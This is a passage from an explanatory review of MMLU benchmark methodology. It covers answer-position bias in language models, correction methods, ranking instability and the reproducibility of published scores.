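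In one example, the question is what type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini answered A in all four rotations. Option A was heat, the correct answer, in the first rotation, and electrical, solar and light in the others. The question counts as a flip because the option Phi-3-mini chose changed every time.

A question that doesn't flip cannot make the letter counts uneven, because its chosen option appears once at each letter. Take ten questions in four rotations, or 40 answers. Suppose a model sticks to one option on eight questions and always answers A on the other two. The eight stable questions add eight answers to every letter, and the two flipping questions add eight more to A. The totals are 16, 8, 8 and 8, or 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. Among the flipping questions alone, the shares are 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%, with a standard deviation of 43.3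 points. Ok and colleagues call this second figure the skew, and

spread of letter choices = flip rate × skew = 0.2 × 43.3 ≈ 8.7 points.

The equation always holds when every option appears equally often at every letter. The stable questions move each letter's share towards 25%, so they shrink every deviation from 25% by the same proportion.

A second model could reach the same totals if eight of its ten questions flip, with 14 of their 32 answers on A and six on each other letter. The two stable questions bring the totals to 16, 8, 8 and 8. The spread is still 8.7 points, but it comes from a flip rate of 0.8 and a skew of only 10.8. A single bias score doesn't distinguish a model with a few strongly biased answers from one whose answers flip often.

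Across the 41 models, the more accurate ones flipped their answers much less often (a rank correlation of −0.95). Flips were most common where the two leading options had similar probabilities. The skew, by contrast, was only weakly related to accuracy and depended mainly on the model's prior for each letter.

Corrections also affect the two factors differently. Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with a method that asks each question in one order and in its reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities and picks the largest product. Reversal moves an option from A to D or from B to C, so a steady preference for earlier letters cancels out. A preference for A and D over B and C does not. This table gives averages over the benchmarks with at least three options:

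| Method | Accuracy range (points) | Model pairs that change order (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in share of stable wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 | 15.4 | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Order and reverse | 8.2 | 10.6 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then order and reverse | 5.3 | 10.6 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

The accuracy range is the gap between a model's best and worst scores when all the correct answers are placed at one letter, then at another. Both methods roughly halved it. PriDe mostly lowered the skew, leaving the flip rate almost unchanged, and as many pairs of models as before switched rank between rotations. Combining each answer order with its reverse removed about a third of the flips, and fewer pairs switched rank. But some of that stability came from repeated wrong answers, as the share of questions with the same wrong answer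 in every rotation rose by 6.2 percentage points, more than twice the gain in accuracy.

A stricter rule counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in all four rotations of the answer options. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) uses this rule to reduce the effect of lucky guesses. If a model guesses each letter with a fixed probability, its chance of being right four times is the product of the four probabilities. That product is largest when all four are 1/4, so the chance is at most 1 in 256, compared with 1 in 4 for a single random guess. A model that always guesses A never passes. The rule also gives no credit for knowledge that leads to the right answer in only three rotations.

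### How far the bias persists

Ali put 500 MMLU questions to 24 models and read the letters they wrote. With the answer options in their original order, Llama-3.2-1B answered A in 81% of its replies. It was accurate when the correct answer was at A but scored below 25% when the correct answer was at B, C or D. Gemma-2-9B was about equally accurate at all four positions.

When correct answers are spread almost evenly across the letters, as they were in this sample, a letter preference that affects only guesses barely changes the expected score. But it changes which questions the model gets right, and that can look like a pattern in what the model knows. Ali looked for questions that the 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what overall skill would explain. The strongest pattern followed the letter of the correct answer. When rotation moved a question's correct answer from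 B to C, models tended to get it right or wrong along with the other questions whose answer was C. Much of this pattern came from Llama-3.2-1B alone.

A preference for certain letters or positions lowers a model's score when it overrides partial knowledge. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) tested two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 300 questions from each of four benchmarks, including MMLU. Averaging the letter probabilities over four rotations of the answer order raised accuracy by 5.3 and 3.8 points, though some of this gain may come from averaging out other errors. Rounding the smaller model's weights to 4 bits made it much more sensitive to order. Its accuracy in a single order fell from 49.4% to 35.1%, but averaging over four rotations raised it to 47.8%.

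Larger models are usually less biased. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2023 test in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, fixing the correct answer at each letter in turn across all of MMLU and scoring generated answers. The table shows the gap in points between each model's scores at its best and worst answer positions. The gap for LLaMA-30B in 2023 was 27 points.

| Model | Direct answer, 0-shot | Direct answer, 5-shot | Step by step, 0-shot | Step by step, 5-shot |
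|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Larger models don't always show less bias. Qwen3-235B had larger gaps than Qwen3-32B when answering directly. Solved examples made the bias far worse for Qwen3-1.7B, and Li and colleagues suggest that this could happen when some letters are correct more often than others in the examples. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for most models, whereas in 2023 it had only lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's RStd from 5.5 to 4.5. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed less bias in its thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering. Low bias in English doesn't guarantee low bias in other languages. On a Chinese translation of MMLU, GPT-5.2's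 gap was 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning.

In newer commercial models, the effect of option order is hard to distinguish from ordinary randomness. These models can answer the same prompt differently, so Ok and colleagues tested three of them on 535 MMLU questions with the options reordered and also repeated the original order. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer on 1.6% of questions when the order changed and on 1.7% when it didn't. For GPT-5.6 Terra the figures were 6.7% and 6.2%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers reliably more often with reordering, at 21.0% against 16.8%. A conservative statistical test detected no uneven use of answer letters in any of the three.

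Results on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, support the same conclusion. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the options of 1,037 questions changed 0.5% to 6.2% of the answers of leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Small models changed 25% to 30% of their answers, but the gains and losses in accuracy balanced out. Random shuffling alone could miss a letter preference, because the correct answers stay spread over the letters. The study therefore also checked how often the models chose each letter and found no significant imbalance.

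High accuracy may hide the bias. Khan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Tamba tested four commercial models with every possible order of the options and could detect position bias only at accuracies of roughly 60% to 95%. The lower limit can't hold for all models, since LLaMA-30B and Llama-3.2-1B showed strong biases at 53% and 35%. The upper limit is probably because a model that changes its answer to a question across four rotations must get at least one of them wrong. A model that averages 98% over the rotations can therefore change its answer on at most 8% of questions, however strongly it prefers a letter when it is unsure.

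## Changes in model rankings and the reproducibility of published scores

Many of the changes described so far raise some models' scores and lower others', which can change the order of a leaderboard. In 2023, for example, Falcon-40B ranked first with one evaluation program and third with two others. Developers often test their own models with their own prompts and software, but readers compare the published scores as if they came from a single test.

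### Which changes reorder the models

Alzahrani and colleagues ran 11 models on MMLU in more than 22 settings. They started from the ranking under 0-shot letter scoring and used Kendall's tau to measure how well other rankings agreed with it:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Eleven models form 11 × 10 / 2 = 55 pairs. When every correct answer is at D, four pairs swap order. Llama-2-70B-chat falls behind Mistral-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, Phi-2 falls behind Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Llama-2-13B overtakes its chat version. The other 51 pairs keep their order, so tau is (51 − 4) / 55, or 0.855.

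Alzahrani and colleagues also report 0.855 for this setting. The formula in their text is a rescaled one, (tau + 1) / 2, which would give 0.927, but the values in their tables match plain tau. A reader who relied on the formula would conclude from 0.855 that eight pairs had swapped instead of four.

The swaps and moves in this table follow from the models' accuracy scores. All rows start from the 0-shot ranking except the last, which starts from the 5-shot ranking.

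| Change | Pairs that swap, of 55 | Kendall's tau | Largest move (places) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct answers at A | 15 | 0.455 | 10 |
| All correct answers at B | 13 | 0.527 | 8 |
| All correct answers at C | 13 | 0.527 | 5 |
| All correct answers at D | 4 | 0.855 | 2 |
| Cloze scoring | 13 | 0.527 | 5 |
| Common symbols such as & and # for letters | 11 | 0.600 | 4 |
| Rare symbols for letters | 10 | 0.636 | 4 |
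| Full-answer scoring | 8 | 0.709 | 4 |
| Options shuffled, each with its letter | 3 | 0.891 | 2 |
| "Correct Answer:" for "Answer:" | 2 | 0.927 | 1 |
| Subject name left out | 1 | 0.964 | 1 |
| Examples from other subjects | 1 or 2 | 0.964 or 0.927 | 1 or 2 |

Llama-2-7B moves the most. It is last in the original ranking, with 41.8%, but when every correct answer is A, it scores 66.4% and comes first, just ahead of Yi-34B. The abstract, however, gives the largest shift as eight places, which fits Llama-2-7B-chat's rise from tenth to second when every correct answer is B. The text also lists Llama-2-7B among the models that never move more than two places, which is inconsistent with its scores.

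These rows are stress tests, since published scores don't come from tests where every answer is A. In the real test, 22.9% of the correct answers are A and 26.9% are D, so a model that always answered D would score only 4 points higher than one that always answered A. Individual subjects can be much less balanced. In high school statistics, the answer is D for 102 of the 216 questions and for four of the five standard examples, so a model that copied the most common letter in those examples would score 47%.

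Changing the prompt's wording hardly affects how models rank. Leaving out the subject name changed no 0-shot score by more than 0.6 points, and using "Correct Answer:" changed none by more than 1.4. With five examples in the prompt, neither change swapped any pair of models. Using examples from other subjects lowered scores by 0.3 to 2.8 points, but most models lost similar amounts, so the ranking stayed the same. Replacing the examples with trivial questions that GPT-4 wrote so that any chatbot could answer them swapped two or three pairs relative to the 0-shot ranking.

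A likely reason for the difference is that models vary in which answer letters they prefer and in how well they connect letters to options. Changing the symbols, changing the scoring rule or fixing the answer position interferes with one or both, while omitting the subject name does not.

Kendall's tau also counts every swap equally, however small the gap between the models. Yi-6B and Llama-2-70B-chat start 0.01 points apart, a difference of one or two questions, and they are the only pair that swaps when the subject name is missing. Cloze scoring makes swaps easier because it puts all 11 models within 9 points of each other, compared with 32 under letter scoring. Even so, some of its effects are large. Yi-6B loses 18.7 points and drops from third to eighth, while Llama-2-7B loses only 1.0.

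Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that models such as Yi-6B may have overfitted to the style of the test, but they could not check this because the training data is not public. Such overfitting is at least possible, since Biderman and colleagues report that some people fine-tuned models to match the Open LLM Leaderboard's format, down to the separators used by particular versions of the harness.

The evidence on random reordering is mixed. On the full test, shuffling the options together with their letters changed the order of only three pairs of models. In another experiment, on 300 questions from the three hand-edited subjects, shuffling the options gave a tau of 0.564 and moved Yi-6B from third to ninth. Some of the difference between these results is probably noise, because a score near 40% on 300 questions has a standard error of 2.8 points and five of the models started within 4 points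 of each other.

One of the paper's results does not support the conclusion drawn from it. The researchers tested whether models would be misled by five solved examples whose correct answers all had the same letter, and reported drops in accuracy of up to 28 points. But the table appears to compare an average over three subjects with a baseline from all 57. Phi-2's reported baseline is 56.8%, but its 5-shot score on the three subjects alone is 41.0%. With the patterned examples it scored between 36.7% and 41.7%, so most of its apparent drop comes from the change of subjects.

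### The case for full-answer scoring

Alzahrani and colleagues recommend replacing letter scoring with full-answer scoring, which reduced selection bias for most of the models they tested while keeping all the options in the prompt. Cloze scoring reduced the bias further, but it omits the options from the prompt, so it is not really a multiple-choice test.

Full-answer scoring lowered accuracy for every model, by 4.0 to 16.6 points, and changed the order of eight pairs of models. The experiment does not show that the new order is closer to the models' real knowledge, because there is no independent ranking to compare it with.

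Full-answer scoring did not make the ranking stable either. When the researchers shuffled the options in the three edited subjects under full-answer scoring, tau was 0.527 with no examples and 0.382 with five. Under letter scoring with no examples, it was 0.564. The 300 questions are too few to show that full-answer scoring is worse, but nothing in the results suggests that it is better. The researchers acknowledge that their recommendation is "still not completely robust" and that they found no full solution. Ok and colleagues later found that correcting for letter preference alone left rank reversals as common as before.

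### Published scores against an independent re-run

Published scores can also disagree because each developer can choose a different procedure. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) compared the published scores of 25 models with results from its own runs. Those runs covered all 57 subjects and scored the models' generated answers. Every model received the same five examples per subject and, where possible, the same prompt.

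Their results differed from the published scores by up to 5.0 points, and the pattern depended on whether the model was closed or open-weight. All eight closed models, which outsiders can use only through a company's service, scored 1.4 to 5.0 points below their makers' figures. Of the 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, 16 came within 1.8 points of the published scores, and most scored slightly higher. The other, Mistral-7B, scored 3.5 points lower.

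| Model | Access | Published (%) | HELM (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | closed | 86.8 | 84.6 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | closed | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | closed | 81.2 | 78.6 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | open | 79.5 | 79.3 | −0.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | closed | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | open | 77.6 | 77.8 | +0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | open | 60.1 | 56.6 | −3.5 |

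These differences are large enough to change the order of some models. PaLM 2 leads Llama 3 70B in the published scores but trails it in HELM's, and Claude 2.1 loses its lead over Mixtral 8x22B. Across all 25 models, 15 of the 300 pairs change order. In 12 of those 15, a closed model drops below an open-weight one.

The pattern has possible explanations other than companies inflating their scores. Many developers did not publish enough of their prompts for anyone to recreate them. The GPT-4 and PaLM 2 papers reported scores for internal versions of the models that outsiders could not use. Anthropic's service rejected HELM's standard prompt for Claude 2 because the prompt did not follow Anthropic's conversation format. Claude 3 tended to answer in full sentences, so Mai and Liang added an instruction to answer with a single letter. Five of the eight closed models were Claude models, and a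 prompt designed for other models may not have suited them.

Outside testers can also disagree with each other. Google reported 71.8% for Gemini Pro, while HELM got 70.0% and a 2023 study by Akter and colleagues, which Mai and Liang cite, got 65.2%.

Developers' scores on another test, GPQA, also give little reason to assume inflation. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, compared developers' scores on this difficult science test with its own results for leading models released from 2023 to 2025. Most agreed closely, and systematic overestimates were rare. In separate work on why scores differ, Epoch AI found that the largest source of evaluation errors was faults in the services testers use to access models, especially new ones. Such a fault can lower the tester's result and so make an honest published score look too high.

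### Prompting methods and averages

Two accurate scores can still not be comparable if they come from different prompting methods. When Google announced Gemini Ultra, it compared the model's MMLU score of 90.0% with GPT-4's 5-shot score. Gemini Ultra's score came from a more elaborate method, chain of thought with uncertainty routing. In this method, the model writes out several lines of reasoning, and the program takes the majority answer if enough of them agree. Otherwise, the program uses the model's most probable answer.

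With ordinary 5-shot prompting, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, 2.7 points below GPT-4's published 5-shot score of 86.4%. Gemini Ultra was 3.6 points ahead in Google's comparison, which used a more elaborate method for Gemini Ultra but not for GPT-4. That method may be a fair measure of what a model can do with more computation, but a comparison would have to use it for both models.

The choice of average can also make scores differ. If subject s has nₛ questions and the model's accuracy on it is aₛ, the two averages are:

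- over questions: the sum of nₛ × aₛ, divided by 14,042;
- over subjects: the sum of aₛ, divided by 57.

Professional law has 1,534 questions, which make up 10.9% of the average over questions but only 1.8% of the average over subjects. A 20-point gain in law adds 2.2 points to the question average and 0.4 to the subject average. A subject with 100 questions, such as abstract algebra, counts for 0.7% of the question average and 1.8% of the subject average. Llama-2-7B refused every moral scenarios question in Wang and colleagues' test, so it could score at most 93.6% averaged over questions and 98.2% averaged over subjects.

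Biderman and colleagues note that reports often don't say how they averaged MMLU scores, so readers have to work it out from the subject scores, if those are available. In August 2023, the user ykoreeda (2023) reported in *MMLU reproducibility issue* that they could not reproduce the Open LLM Leaderboard's MMLU figures from the harness's output. A member of the leaderboard's staff replied that the displayed score was the plain average of the subject scores and that the leaderboard processed results with its own code.

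HELM also has two MMLU scores. Its smaller leaderboard, HELM Lite, uses only 514 questions from five subjects. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 2 points, compared with 0.4 for the full test.

### What recent reports disclose

MMLU is old for a language-model benchmark, but developers and researchers still use it. *Position* (2026), a critique of claims about the best-performing models, covers ten benchmarks, of which only MMLU was published before 2024. By then HELM's MMLU leaderboard had grown to 79 models.

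Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) gives MMLU scores for small models designed for phones and laptops. The company built its own evaluation harness because small models often don't answer in the expected format, which can cause standard harnesses to miss correct answers. It tested competing models with the same harness and warned that its results "may differ from other reported scores".

The report describes its MMLU procedure in some detail. The prompt presents the five standard examples as earlier turns in a conversation, using the model's chat template. The program takes the most probable next token and ignores any spaces around it. If that token is not A, B, C or D, the program chooses the most probable of the four letters. The five example answers should help avoid the chat-template failure described earlier.

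That description is enough to rebuild most of the test, but the harness is internal, and the MMLU entry doesn't specify which average it uses. The report also compares scores from two different procedures. Liquid AI states that LFM2-1.2B keeps about 85% of its MMLU performance when the test is translated into other languages. But the English test used five examples and a chat template, while the translated test used neither, so the difference may not come from language alone.

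Some published MMLU scores can be reproduced. *dQwen3.5* (Xue, Rout and colleagues, September 2026) re-tested three diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of always writing from left to right. The tests used 5-shot prompts, all 14,042 questions and letter scoring.

| Model | Published (%) | Re-run (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 65.9 | 65.9 | 0.0 |
| Dream-7B | 69.5 | 71.5 | +2.0 |
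| Dream-Coder-7B | 65.6 | 65.4 | −0.2 |

The ranking of the three models did not change. On programming tests, two scores in the same study differed from the published ones by about 13 points. Xue and colleagues attribute this to different rules for generating and processing the code. Letter scoring leaves less room for such differences because it uses only the probabilities of one token.

Wider surveys suggest that most reports disclose less. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 5,079 published results on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, covering 401 models and eight reporting organisations. Of these, 98% lacked at least one item from a minimal list of the details needed to repeat a run. Only 12 of the models had results from both their developer and an outside tester to compare. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) looked at Hugging Face discussions and found that about half of those on benchmarks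 involved trouble reproducing a score, though there were only 12 such discussions.

Reports also tend to omit the inference engine, the software that runs the model and computes its outputs. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues of 9,018 papers in which researchers ran language models on their own machines. Among the papers that released no code, only about 36% named the engine. With the same prompts and hardware, switching engines changed one model's score on GSM8K, the mathematics test, by as much as 16.6 points. The effect on MMLU is probably smaller under letter scoring, because there is no long answer over which small numerical differences can build up.

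### What a repeatable score requires

Publishing the prompt is necessary but not sufficient, as Biderman and colleagues point out. They recommend releasing the exact evaluation code and, where that is impossible, describing the procedure in full. Together with Verma's list of what should accompany an MMLU score, their advice implies that a report should state:

- the exact version of the model and its tokenizer, and any compression of its weights;
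- the questions used, and the random seed if they are a sample;
- the complete prompt, including the chat template, the solved examples and their order;
- the scoring rule, with the token position for letter scoring, or the token limit and answer-reading rule for generated answers;
- whether the score averages over questions or subjects;
- the name and version of the harness and of the inference engine, with any changes to their default settings;
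- the standard error, and the number of runs if the model's answers can vary.

A harness name, version and task configuration can cover several of these items if the tester changed nothing else. For closed models, even a complete list may not be enough, because the company can withdraw the tested version. Saved outputs help in that case. Mai and Liang publish every prompt and reply from their runs, so anyone can rescore the replies with a different answer-reading rule or average without access to the model.
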